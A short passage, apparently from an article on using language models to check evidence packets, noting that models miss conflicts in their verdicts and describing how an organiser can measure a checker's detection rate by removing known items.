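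When Xu asked about the conflicts separately, in a fresh session, two of the models identified about two-thirds of those that their verdicts had not reflected. This resembles the effect of asking students to rate the side they had not read. An organiser who uses a model to check packets should therefore ask it which evidence supports each verdict and what is missing, rather than whether the packet looks fair.

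The organiser can also test the checker by removing known items from complete packets. If the checker detects 45 of 50 omissions, its estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of omission the organiser thought to test.
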